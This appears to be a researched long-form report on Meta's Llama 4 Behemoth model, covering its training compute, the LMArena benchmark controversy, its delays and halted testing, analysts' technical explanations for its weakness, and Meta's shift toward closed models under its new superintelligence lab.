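Behemoth had about five times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but took only about 1.4 times as much computation to train. It trained on nearly twice as many tokens but used 29 per cent fewer parameters for each one.

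The number of tokens is the most uncertain part of this estimate. In a passage about Behemoth's pre-training, Meta wrote that "the overall data mixture for training" contained more than 30 trillion tokens, but it did not say that Behemoth had processed all of them, or each only once. Scout trained on 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on 22 trillion, so the size of the mixture is an uncertain guide to any one model. Training Behemoth on 22 trillion tokens would have taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as Llama 3.1 405B, while training it on 40 trillion would have taken 6.9 × 10²⁵.

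Epoch AI also estimates 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. It rates the estimate as high-precision but calls it preliminary because the model was still in training. Epoch AI, too, worked from the parameter count and dataset size, so its agreement confirms the arithmetic but does little to test the assumption about tokens.

Another rough check, against Meta's hardware figures, shows that the estimate of 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations is realistic. Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips, each of which performed about 390 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the training would take about 48 days without interruptions, or some 37 million chip-hours, compared with the 7.4 million Meta reported for Scout and Maverick together. If Behemoth was the "larger model" that Zuckerberg mentioned in January, there had also been time for most or all of the main run before the announcement in April.

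Behemoth may well have had more parameters than any other model Zuckerberg knew of, but Epoch AI estimates that at least two other models took more computation to train. It puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations and Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, almost nine times as many as Behemoth. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is imprecise, but the one for Grok 3 is among Epoch AI's firmer figures.

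A model's capability depends on more than the computation used to train it. Meta argued that a mixture-of-experts model is better than a dense one trained with the same computation, and better data and post-training would also have helped. Even so, Behemoth was a smaller step up from Llama 3.1 405B than its parameter count suggests, and the increase in training computation was far smaller than the increase from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 405B.

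### The LMArena episode

In its announcement, Meta highlighted a score from LMArena, a public website that ranks models by votes from its visitors. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 64 per cent of the time. Meta reported that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417, which put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

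In a 7 April update, The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that several testers had found large differences between the downloadable Maverick and the experimental version on LMArena, even when they used the instructions Meta recommended. The experimental version also dropped from second place to fifth in LMArena's ranking that corrects for style, such as the length and formatting of answers.

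At the same time, Meta faced a more serious accusation, that it had trained its models on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, wrote, "That's simply not true and we would never do that." He blamed the models' uneven quality on the services running them, which had received the models as soon as they were ready and needed several days to set them up properly. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* noted that the rumours concerned Maverick and Scout.

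Al-Dahle's explanation could account for some poor results, but it does not address the difference on LMArena, where Meta had entered another model. Meta was vaguer about that, telling the news site The Verge that it experimented with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. heise online added that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised entries. Meta had also labelled the version as experimental in its announcement. But it was wrong to advertise the open model with a different model's score.

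LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests. In them, the experimental version tended to write longer answers, with more formatting and many emoticons. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. It changed its rules and added the public version, which anyone could download, to the site. By 12 April, that version ranked 32nd. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* noted that this was below GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released the year before.

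That rank probably makes Maverick look worse than it was. The Decoder pointed out that the differences between neighbouring scores were often tiny, and that Qwen 2.5, an older Chinese model, ranked above Claude Sonnet 3.7. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave Maverick a score of 49 across seven standard benchmarks, then raised it to 50 after correcting how it marked multiple-choice answers. This put Maverick ahead of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a few points behind DeepSeek's V3. Maverick did badly on long documents. It correctly answered 28 per cent of questions about stories of 120,000 tokens, compared with 16 per cent for Scout and 91 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had advertised context lengths of one million tokens for Maverick and ten million for Scout.

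Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists the public model as 15th of the 101 models the group tracked at the time. Llama 3.1 405B was second of 67 when it came out. Maverick was a good, cheap model and the best Meta had released, but it did not take the lead Meta had wanted for Llama 4.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The Decoder quoted him as saying that Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

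LeCun's account goes further than Meta's acknowledgement in April 2025, because he described several versions and several benchmarks, while Meta acknowledged a special version for LMArena. Fortune (2026) later wrote that Meta itself had admitted using specialised, unreleased versions. LeCun was in a position to know, though he was also leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta's AI work. He did not accuse the team of training on test questions, so his remark does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial.

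### How far to trust Behemoth's scores

None of this proves that Behemoth's scores were false. Briefly's *Yann LeCun* interprets his remark as referring to versions of Maverick and Scout, and the quoted passages do not mention Behemoth. The trick that worked on LMArena also would not have helped much on the tests Meta cited for Behemoth. MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond have right and wrong answers, so a friendly tone or emoticons would not raise a model's score.

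LeCun's broader charge is more troubling, because a team could improve its results on fixed tests by using one version of a model for mathematics and another for science. Each score would be genuine, but no single version would have achieved them all. There is no direct evidence that Meta did this with Behemoth. But Meta was still training the model, so it must have had more than one version to choose from, and it did not say which had produced the scores.

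Outside tests of Maverick suggest that Meta's figures were more reliable for some abilities than for others. The public model did reasonably well on standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the kind Meta cited for Behemoth, and much worse on long documents and in the popular vote. Behemoth could have had the same pattern. Its high scores in science and mathematics are plausible, but it could still have disappointed people who used it for other work. Independent researchers could check Maverick within a week because they had the weights. They had neither weights nor paid access for Behemoth, and the only published scores are Meta's own.

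## May to July 2025: Behemoth is delayed and testing stops

Less than six weeks after Meta published Behemoth's scores, The Wall Street Journal reported that some Meta engineers and researchers doubted the model would live up to those scores. Two months later, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth and that the teams working on it had stopped testing it. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources.

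### The release date slips

The Journal published its story on 15 May 2025, citing people familiar with the matter. *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (Babu, 2025) summarised it for Reuters. Meta had first scheduled the release for April, to coincide with LlamaCon, its first AI conference for developers. It then moved the target to June, and by mid-May to "fall or later".

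These were all internal targets. Nusca (2025) pointed out in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. Speakers at LlamaCon mentioned Behemoth but gave no update on when it might be ready, according to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*. It is unclear whether Meta had already abandoned its April target when it previewed the model on April 5.

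According to the Journal's sources, Behemoth was delayed because engineers were struggling to improve it significantly, and staff questioned whether it was enough of an advance over earlier versions to justify a public release. This is plausible given Meta's own figures from April, which showed Behemoth only slightly ahead of Maverick.

Some developers also worried that Behemoth would not perform as well in practice as Meta had claimed in comparisons with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. The LMArena episode had just shown how quickly outsiders could check such claims, and Behemoth would have faced the same scrutiny whether Meta published the weights or sold access.

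According to the Journal, senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the lack of progress. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) recounted that they were considering "significant management changes" in the group responsible. Eleven of the 14 researchers who created the first Llama model had already left Meta, and a different team had built the recent versions. The complaints about performance came more than six weeks before Meta founded its new AI division and changed the leadership.

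Meta declined to comment to the Journal and did not immediately respond to Reuters or Engadget. Its shares fell more than 3 per cent that day, and SiliconANGLE attributed the fall to the story. Meta had a reason to correct the report if it was wrong, though large companies often decline to discuss unreleased products. The many other articles about the delay that week add little independent evidence, because they mostly retold the Journal's story.

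### Training ends and testing stops

In mid-July, the Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor internal performance, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?*. The teams working on Behemoth stopped testing it after Meta announced its superintelligence lab in June.

If this is correct, Meta's only stated reason for holding the model back, that its training was unfinished, no longer applied by July.

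The Times also reported that senior members of the new lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model. The story's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*, attributes this to two people with knowledge of the matter. Siegler noted in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, a commentary on the report, that Meta had not yet made a final decision.

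A Meta spokesperson responded, "Our position on open source AI is unchanged." They added that Meta planned to keep releasing leading open models, had not released everything it developed in the past, and expected to train both open and closed models. In the statement Siegler quoted, the spokesperson did not mention Behemoth or dispute that it had performed badly.

The halt in testing is weaker evidence of poor quality than the earlier delays. A finished model needs more tests before release, so stopping them would have made a release unlikely. But engineers who expect a reorganisation may put a project aside before anyone has finished judging it. The delays are harder to explain by a reorganisation, since Meta had postponed the model twice before the new lab existed. None of the concerns in these accounts was about safety or the cost of running Behemoth.

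### An analyst's account of what went wrong

The most detailed technical explanation comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and the chip industry. On 11 July, a few days before the Times story, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) called Behemoth a "failed run" in *Meta Superintelligence*. They believed the main causes were the model's attention design, a change in how it assigned tokens to experts, problems with its data, and poorly managed experiments. They also thought Meta was far behind in training models to reason. (The first author is Dylan Patel, not Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Zuckerberg.)

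The firm's outside analysis did not cite internal documents or named engineers for its technical claims. Meta has not published a technical report on Behemoth that would confirm or refute them.

Attention is the step in which a model uses earlier tokens to process the current one. In the standard design, the model can use all of the earlier tokens, so a text of 10,000 tokens involves about 50 million pairs of tokens in each layer, and doubling the length roughly quadruples that number. Chunked attention divides the text into blocks and limits each token to the earlier tokens in its own block. With blocks of 1,000 tokens, the same text involves about five million pairs.

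The disadvantage appears at the boundary between blocks. Token 1,000 can draw on the 999 tokens before it, but token 1,001 starts a new block and can draw on none of them. Other models avoid this break by using a sliding window, which lets each token draw on a fixed number of preceding tokens regardless of its position. Some of Behemoth's layers had attention across the whole text, but Patel and colleagues thought these did not make up for the loss.

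The analysts argued that this especially harmed reasoning. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If it derives a number in one block, most of its layers cannot access that number while processing the next. They believed Meta lacked long-text tests good enough to catch the problem in time.

Public information about Llama 4 fits this explanation but does not confirm it. Meta wrote in April that the design alternated different kinds of attention layers to help the models handle long texts, and Maverick did badly on long stories in an independent test. But Patel and colleagues wrote that the smaller models had avoided some of Behemoth's flaws, without specifying which, so Maverick's results may not be a good guide to Behemoth's. A better test would give Behemoth the same problem with more and more text between the facts it needed. If chunking was the cause, accuracy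 should fall sharply when those facts landed in different blocks.

**A change in routing**

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores how well each token suits each expert. Most developers use token-choice routing, in which the router picks the highest-scoring experts for each token. Every token then gets the same number of experts, but some experts may receive far more tokens than others. Overloaded experts become a bottleneck, and those that receive few tokens learn less.

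Expert-choice routing, which Google introduced in 2022, reverses the selection, so the router picks the highest-scoring tokens for each expert. With T tokens, E experts and an average of K experts per token, each expert takes K × T / E tokens. Patel and colleagues gave the example of a training step with about 128,000 tokens. With one expert per token on average, each of Behemoth's 16 experts would process about 8,000 tokens. Keeping the experts equally busy makes better use of the chips. But several experts may process the same token while other tokens get fewer experts, which can make the model worse with unfamiliar material.

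Expert choice also causes a problem when the model writes an answer. During training, the router can compare a token with later tokens in the same text, but those do not exist yet when the model is writing, so the router has only one new token from each conversation to compare. Developers therefore usually have to finish training with token choice.

According to Patel and colleagues, Meta made this switch partway through training. They did not consider that unusual, but believed it left Behemoth meaningfully worse than a model that had used token choice throughout. Analytics India Magazine wrote in its summary that the switch had led to instabilities, but the analysts had described only a loss of performance.

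Meta's description of how Maverick assigns tokens to experts matches token choice. One would expect a finished model to use token choice, so the description does not show how Behemoth's training began. Meta's training records could show whether performance fell at the switch. Measuring the lasting damage would be harder because it would require comparing Behemoth with a similar model trained on token choice from the start, and Meta may never have trained one that large.

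**Problems with the data.** Patel and colleagues reported that Meta had relied on public collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl, and then switched during Behemoth's training to pages gathered by its own crawler. In their view, the new source was better in principle, but Meta struggled to clean it and remove duplicates because it had not tested the process at that scale. A model that sees the same passage many times may memorise it instead of learning something more general. The analysts added that Meta, unlike its leading rivals, did not use YouTube data, which may have made it harder to train a model to handle images and video as well as text.

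The analysts' data estimate is doubtful. They seem to have meant that Behemoth needed three or four times as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, or roughly 45 to 60 trillion. Meta had described the overall mixture as more than 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. Meta's wording allows for the higher figure, but the difference is a reason to be careful with the analysts' other claims about the data. A record of Behemoth's test scores before and after the change of crawler would be much stronger evidence.

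Before a large run, developers usually test a design change by training two small models that differ only in that change. They then repeat the test at larger sizes, because an improvement in a small model can disappear in a big one. Patel and colleagues believed that Meta had put some changes into Behemoth without adequately testing them this way. They also said that researchers favoured competing approaches and nobody in charge chose one.

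They used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to illustrate how hard such experiments are. OpenAI measured the model's progress on the company's private code, which it assumed the model had never seen. Partway through training, engineers found that parts of this code had come from public sources. The model had memorised those parts, so its progress was less impressive than it looked.

Meta may have been "very far behind" in reinforcement learning, but in April it had described a substantial effort, including new software that let different parts of the process run without waiting for one another. It also filtered out problems that offered the model nothing to learn, such as those where every attempt earned the same score, which left training with no better attempt to reinforce. Meta reported that this filtering, together with mixing different kinds of problems, improved the model's mathematics, reasoning and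 coding. Behemoth clearly had some reasoning training, but determining whether Meta was well behind its rivals would require Behemoth's scores before and after reinforcement learning, and comparable figures from other laboratories.

All of these problems could plausibly weaken a model, but Patel and colleagues did not estimate how much each contributed. Their claims are specific enough that former Meta engineers or a technical report could confirm them. The analysts also acknowledged that the run had some value, since Meta used Behemoth's predictions to train smaller models.

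### What Meta's leaders said later

Zuckerberg was the first to discuss Llama 4's difficulties, in a July 2025 interview with The Information. Siegler writes in *Meta’s AI Relativity Theory* that, when asked about the models, Zuckerberg said the rest of the field was "accelerating" and "moving faster". This answer is compatible with a disappointing model, but it emphasizes competitors' progress rather than mistakes at Meta.

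On 30 July, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was making "good progress towards Llama 4.1 and 4.2" and was also working on a new generation of models (Meta, *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). In his prepared remarks, he did not mention Behemoth, which he had called the highest-performing base model in the world less than four months earlier.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, was blunter in January 2026, when he told the journalist Alex Heath that Llama 4 was a "disappointment" that "wasn't amazing at anything" (Gairola, 2026, *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Calls Llama 4 A 'Disappointment'*). Bosworth had some incentive to criticize the old models, because he was promoting a new one. He described the early feedback on it from inside the company as "tremendous" (Heath, *Meta's CTO on VR layoffs, glasses, and the next AI model*).

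Bosworth explained more fully six months later to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. He said that a laboratory normally has some people improving its current models while others explore new approaches, but that Meta had put everything into Llama 3, including the ideas it would have needed later, and had "unwittingly killed the pipeline". He said that when Meta started building Llama 4, it was behind on reasoning, mixture-of-experts models and other important techniques.

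Bosworth's comments are the closest a Meta executive has come to supporting the SemiAnalysis account on the record. He and SemiAnalysis both identify reasoning and mixture-of-experts models as weaknesses. But Bosworth was speaking about Llama 4 in general, and a lack of experience with these models does not prove that Meta damaged Behemoth by changing its routing.

Yann LeCun gave a somewhat different explanation in his January 2026 interview. He said Meta's researchers had promising new ideas, but the product teams chose things that were "essentially safe and proven", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* paraphrased him. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, accused the Llama 4 team of adopting design changes it had not tested properly. Both could be true if Meta neglected long-term research, fell behind, and then hurried to adopt techniques that other companies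 already understood. LeCun also said he had hardly been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen these decisions first-hand.

Bosworth said that disappointment over Llama 4 had led Zuckerberg to make AI the foundation of the whole company and to recruit new researchers. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis article (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), also attributed the rebuilding of Meta's AI organisation to the "disastrous" release. On this account, Llama 4's poor performance helped bring in the leaders who then took over Behemoth.

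### Other large models that ran into trouble

Other companies also had trouble with very large models. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5 by mid-2024, according to The Decoder, but in February 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4.5 would come first. SiliconANGLE gave the original target as mid-2025 and wrote that OpenAI had released the model intended as GPT-5 under the name GPT-4.5. Anthropic had described Claude 3.5 Opus as "coming soon" but never released it.

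These cases make Behemoth's delay look fairly ordinary. Claude 3.5 Opus is the closer comparison, because Anthropic also announced a large model and then did not ship it. Anthropic keeps its models closed, so it cannot have held the model back over whether to publish the weights. OpenAI did release GPT-4.5, and Meta could similarly have released Behemoth with more modest claims. The Journal had reported that an earlier, more limited version was possible.

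Some observers thought the whole industry was slowing down. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, a data scientist at New York University, told the Journal that progress was "quite small across all the labs, all the models". Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, suggested to SiliconANGLE that developers might be running out of data or reaching the limits of the basic design that nearly all language models share.

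Progress continued, but much of it came from hybrid reasoning models, which can answer directly or work through a problem first. The Decoder noted in May 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were concentrating on these models, which had clearly improved on their predecessors. Meta appeared to have missed this shift. Behemoth's best claim in April was its lead among models that did not reason in steps, and that lead was becoming less valuable while engineers were still trying to improve the model.

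### Behemoth's status since July 2025

Meta does not appear to have announced that it had cancelled Behemoth. Later in 2025, the technology site Notebookcheck reported that the company had abandoned the model after disappointing tests and started again under Alexandr Wang, the head of the new lab.

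## June and July 2025: a new lab, and new reasons for keeping models closed

While Behemoth's release date slipped, Zuckerberg was recruiting new people to run Meta's AI work. On 12 June 2025, Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with people to label data, improve training examples and test models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta. In *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, O'Brien (2025) described the deal as a push to revive the company's AI efforts and noted that Meta still hadn't released Behemoth.

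### New managers for Meta's models

According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), Meta's stake in Scale carried no votes, and only a few of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees would move to Meta. Scale also agreed to do more work for Meta, but the deal looks largely like an expensive way to hire Wang and a few colleagues.

On 30 June, Zuckerberg announced the new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in an internal memo that Fortune obtained. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, reported that the division included Meta's product teams, its long-standing research group FAIR, the "foundations" team that worked on its main models, and a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer and head of the whole division. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of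 GitHub, took charge of products and applied research. The memo named 11 researchers Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Goldman thought some of Meta's scientists might resent working for Wang, who was not a computer scientist.

The foundations team survived the founding of MSL but lasted only until August. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* drew on reports of another memo, which dissolved the team. Its leaders, Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel, moved to "strategic" projects and reported to Wang. Al-Dahle had defended Llama 4's benchmark scores in April. TBD Lab (short for "to be determined") took over responsibility for Llama. Wang led the lab himself, and it planned to put several recruits from other companies in senior roles. The Information counted this as Meta's fourth AI reorganisation in six months.

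Meta laid off no one in the August reorganisation, but many of the people who had worked on Llama 4 left. LeCun said in his January 2026 interview, quoted by The Decoder, that "a lot of people have left" and that he expected more to follow.

On Meta's earnings call on 30 July, Zuckerberg explained why he wanted the new team to be small (Meta, 2025). Hundreds or thousands of engineers can improve Instagram's recommendations at once, he said, because each can test a change without understanding the whole system. For frontier research he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". SemiAnalysis had blamed Behemoth's troubles partly on leaders' failure to choose between rival technical approaches, and a smaller team under one leader would be a sensible remedy.

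Wang now ran model development, but any move from open to closed models needed Zuckerberg's approval, according to Investing.com's summary of the New York Times report, *Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025). Wang's team could recommend abandoning Behemoth, but the decision belonged to Zuckerberg, who had written the 2024 letter in favour of open models. This complicates the idea that new leaders dropped Behemoth because they did not share their predecessors' commitment to openness.

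### The talk of a closed model

In the new lab's first two weeks, a small group of its senior members, including Wang, discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. The Times reported the conversation on 14 July, and Siegler said The Information's reporting supported the story. He suspected, without offering evidence, that some of the sources opposed the change and hoped publicity would stop it.

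The story links two decisions that Meta could have made separately. It could have dropped Behemoth and made the next model open, or finished Behemoth and kept it closed. The group discussed abandoning the model altogether, which suggests that its openness was not the only problem, since keeping the weights private would have been much easier than starting again.

Meta replied that its position was unchanged, that it had always kept some models back, and that it expected to train both open and closed models. This was accurate only in a narrow sense. Zuckerberg had made a similar reservation in April 2024, but Meta had published the weights of its largest Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and outside developers had come to expect the same of each generation. Meta also promised to keep releasing "leading open source models", but it could keep that promise while withholding stronger models.

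Siegler called the reply spin. He expected Meta to keep its most advanced models closed and selectively open older and smaller ones, as he said Google and Anthropic did. Meta did something close to this between August and October 2026, when it published the weights of Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open but kept its most capable model, Muse Wonder, closed.

### The letter of 30 July

Zuckerberg set out Meta's new goal in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of about 600 words. Most of it describes a future product, an AI that knows each user well, helps them pursue their own goals, and, through a pair of glasses, sees what they see and hears what they hear. He wrote that others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted instead to automate all valuable work and have humanity live on the proceeds.

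Zuckerberg discussed open source in one short paragraph. He wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should reach as many people as possible. He then warned that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He ended by saying that a free society still requires giving people as much power as possible.

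The wording commits Meta to very little. "Careful" could mean testing a model longer before publishing it, publishing only smaller models, or publishing none. Zuckerberg also promised to share superintelligence's benefits, which a company can do through a free app without releasing the model's weights. In 2024 he had argued that people needed the weights themselves so they could adapt a model and not depend on its developer.

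The warning is also about future AI. On the earnings call, Zuckerberg defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Behemoth was nowhere near that. Even Meta's own figures put it behind OpenAI's o1 on both tests for which the two models had published scores. The letter does not mention Behemoth or Llama, and it gives no test result, threshold or example of a model that would be too dangerous to open.

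Zuckerberg also didn't explain what had changed in his thinking about risk. In 2024 he had argued that openness made accidents less likely and kept any one company from becoming too powerful. Superintelligence would make the concentration of power a more serious worry. If he now thought the danger of misuse outweighed it, the letter was the natural place to explain why.

Nolan wrote that one of the risks Zuckerberg had in mind was that AI might become a force for "replacing large swaths of society". Zuckerberg used that phrase in a later paragraph, about what people will use superintelligence for. It is hard to see how closing the weights would help with mass unemployment, and a company worried about a few firms automating everybody's work might well prefer to open them.

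Zuckerberg did describe one new development. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. In 2024 he had said that a qualitative change might make him reconsider releasing models openly, and AI that speeds up its own development could reasonably count as one. His example on the call was more modest. Teams inside Meta had adapted Llama 4 to build agents that helped improve Facebook's algorithm, in low volume and with no major effect on that quarter's results. He did not specify which Llama 4 model they used. If it was Scout or Maverick, anyone with the necessary skill could have built similar agents from weights that Meta had already published.

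### What Zuckerberg told investors the same day

On the call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked Zuckerberg how his thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought greater returns on its spending. "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this," Zuckerberg replied. He repeated that Meta had always released some models openly and kept others closed, and said he expected the company to remain a leader in open source.

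He then gave reasons for holding some models back. He said models were becoming so big that they were "just not practical for a lot of other people to use", so Meta would "wrestle with" whether sharing such models was useful or would mainly help competitors. He also said that as companies approached real superintelligence, there was "a whole different set of safety concerns", and referred to his letter.

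The letter mentioned only the safety concern. Zuckerberg raised competition and the size of the models on the investor call, in answer to a question that mentioned financial returns. The call was public and took place the same day, so this doesn't show that he was hiding those reasons, but people who read only the letter would have had an incomplete picture.

These reasons apply to different models. Zuckerberg spoke about size in the present tense, and Behemoth was the obvious example, though he did not name it. The worry about competitors followed from size, because if few ordinary developers can run a model, rival companies make up a larger share of those who can. The safety concern was about systems that did not yet exist, so by his own account it was a reason to be careful with future models and did not explain why Meta withheld Behemoth.

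Later in the call, Ron Josey of Citi asked how new models would increase the use of Meta's assistant, "particularly with Behemoth coming online at some point". Zuckerberg answered that engagement should rise when Meta moved from Llama 4 to Llama 4.1, and that he would not go deep into the plans. He did not confirm that Behemoth was coming or correct the analyst. If the team had already stopped testing it, as the Times had reported two weeks earlier, he could easily have explained why here. He gave investors three possible reasons for withholding a large model but made no statement about Behemoth, which Meta was withholding.

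### Was Behemoth too big to share?

The size argument is the easiest to check. To run a model efficiently, a company has to keep all the model's weights in its chips' memory, including experts that the current token does not use, because the next token may need them. The table shows how many servers the weights alone would fill, assuming that Behemoth has two trillion parameters and each server has 640 gigabytes of memory (eight chips with 80 gigabytes each).

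| Storage per parameter | Llama 3.1 405B | Behemoth |
|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 810 GB, 2 servers | 4,000 GB, 7 servers |
| One byte | 405 GB, 1 server | 2,000 GB, 4 servers |
| Half a byte | 203 GB, 1 server | 1,000 GB, 2 servers |

A model also needs working memory, mainly to store intermediate results for the text it has processed so far. At one byte per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B leaves 235 gigabytes of a server free for this. Behemoth's weights alone would need at least four servers, which would leave 560 gigabytes free. Meta's written announcement put the model at slightly under two trillion parameters, but even at 1.92 trillion, the weights would fill three servers and leave no room to process a conversation. Using half a byte per parameter would reduce the number of servers but might make the answers worse.

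Zuckerberg was right that Behemoth would have been impractical for a lot of people. Most individuals, small companies and university groups can't afford four servers and 32 chips. Linking servers together also makes a model harder to set up and can slow it down.

Adapting Behemoth would have been even harder. A common way of training all of a model's parameters takes about 16 bytes for each one: two for the weight, two for the latest correction to it, and 12 for a more precise copy and running averages of earlier corrections. Llama 3.1 405B would therefore need about 6,500 gigabytes, or 11 servers, and Behemoth about 32,000 gigabytes, or 50 servers. Other methods use less memory by training a small addition and leaving the original weights unchanged, but the developer still has to load the whole model.

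However, the difference from Llama 3.1 405B is one of degree. That model did not fit on a single server at its original precision either, and few of the people who could legally download it owned the hardware to run it. Meta dealt with this in 2024 by getting cloud companies to offer the model and letting developers train smaller models on its answers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could each have provided the four servers Behemoth needed, and it would then have required less computation per token than Llama 3.1 405B. A cloud company could have kept the servers busy and spread their cost across many customers.

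In April 2025, Zuckerberg had treated size as a problem to solve. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, that Behemoth was so big that Meta had needed to build new infrastructure just to post-train it, and that the company was trying to work out how an average developer could use it. He suggested distilling it into models of a reasonable size. He still described Behemoth as "coming up", and summarised Meta's practice as building what it wanted and then open-sourcing it for others. Behemoth was no bigger in July, but he now mentioned size as a reason for doubting whether to share a model at all.

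In the same interview, he said Meta would release a much smaller Llama 4 model, internally called "Little Llama", within a few months. It would have about eight billion parameters, because the version of Llama 3 that size had been the most popular. At one byte per parameter, it would have taken up about eight gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Yet more than a year later, Meta's Llama 4 download page still listed only Scout and Maverick. Meta probably gave up on the rest of the Llama 4 family, including Behemoth, its largest member, since neither size nor concerns about superintelligence can explain why Little Llama never appeared on the page.

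### Would it have helped competitors?

Rivals could have learned from Behemoth by running it, studying its design or training their own models on its answers. Siegler thought openness had already hurt Meta this way, because other developers could distil Llama into perhaps better models, as DeepSeek may have done. The licence would have given Meta only limited protection.

If Behemoth was as strong as Meta claimed in April, releasing it could have meant giving up a real advantage over competitors. But the Journal's sources said in May that it barely improved on earlier models, in which case competitors with better models had little to learn from it. Those reports weaken the argument that Meta kept Behemoth closed for competitive reasons, although a disappointing model can still contain useful techniques, and a company may not want rivals to examine its mistakes.

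Meta could still have sold access to Behemoth without releasing the weights, but two other remarks on the call make it less surprising that it didn't. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said that Meta was focused on its own computing needs and was "not really thinking about external use cases". Zuckerberg expected a much higher return from using Meta's chips to serve its own customers than from renting them out. They were answering questions about infrastructure, not about selling models, but a paid version of Behemoth would have needed the same chips. Meta would have had to divide them between Behemoth and its assistant, and Zuckerberg had told Patel that, for the assistant, fast answers and low cost mattered more than the highest scores.

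### A change of mind about risk, or about money?

Nolan comes closest to taking the letter's safety argument at face value. She described the letter as a warning that AI might soon be too powerful to leave open, and connected it to the reservation Zuckerberg expressed in 2024. She also reported the commercial case for closed models, but noted that Meta did not depend on selling access to its models. The Decoder also saw a more cautious approach in the letter, and inferred that Meta did not plan to release its most advanced AI to the public.

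This reading has some support. Zuckerberg had reserved the right to close a dangerous model long before Behemoth ran into trouble, so he did not invent the condition to excuse a failure. Someone who believes superintelligence is near should also be more careful about publishing weights, because they cannot be taken back. But the reading requires a change of view that he denied on the same day. It also rests on a single sentence, and he did not explain which risks had grown or what evidence had persuaded him.

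Dave Lee, a Bloomberg columnist whose article Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished, accepted that the sentence was about safety but thought it also mattered for Meta's business model. In his view, Zuckerberg had changed course because recent Llama models had fallen behind American competitors and DeepSeek had made them look expensive. Lee also thought that Meta, which had no established business selling AI to companies, needed consumer products to earn back its investment, and that a closed model would make this easier. "Why give away the fruits of all this investment to anyone else?" he asked.

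Meta's finances support him. The company expected capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, about $30 billion more than in 2024 at the midpoint, and a similar increase in 2026. Li did not expect generative AI to contribute meaningfully to revenue in either year. In 2024 Zuckerberg had expected that deciding whether to release models openly would become harder if the model became more of the product. The model is most of the product in a personal assistant that knows its user deeply.

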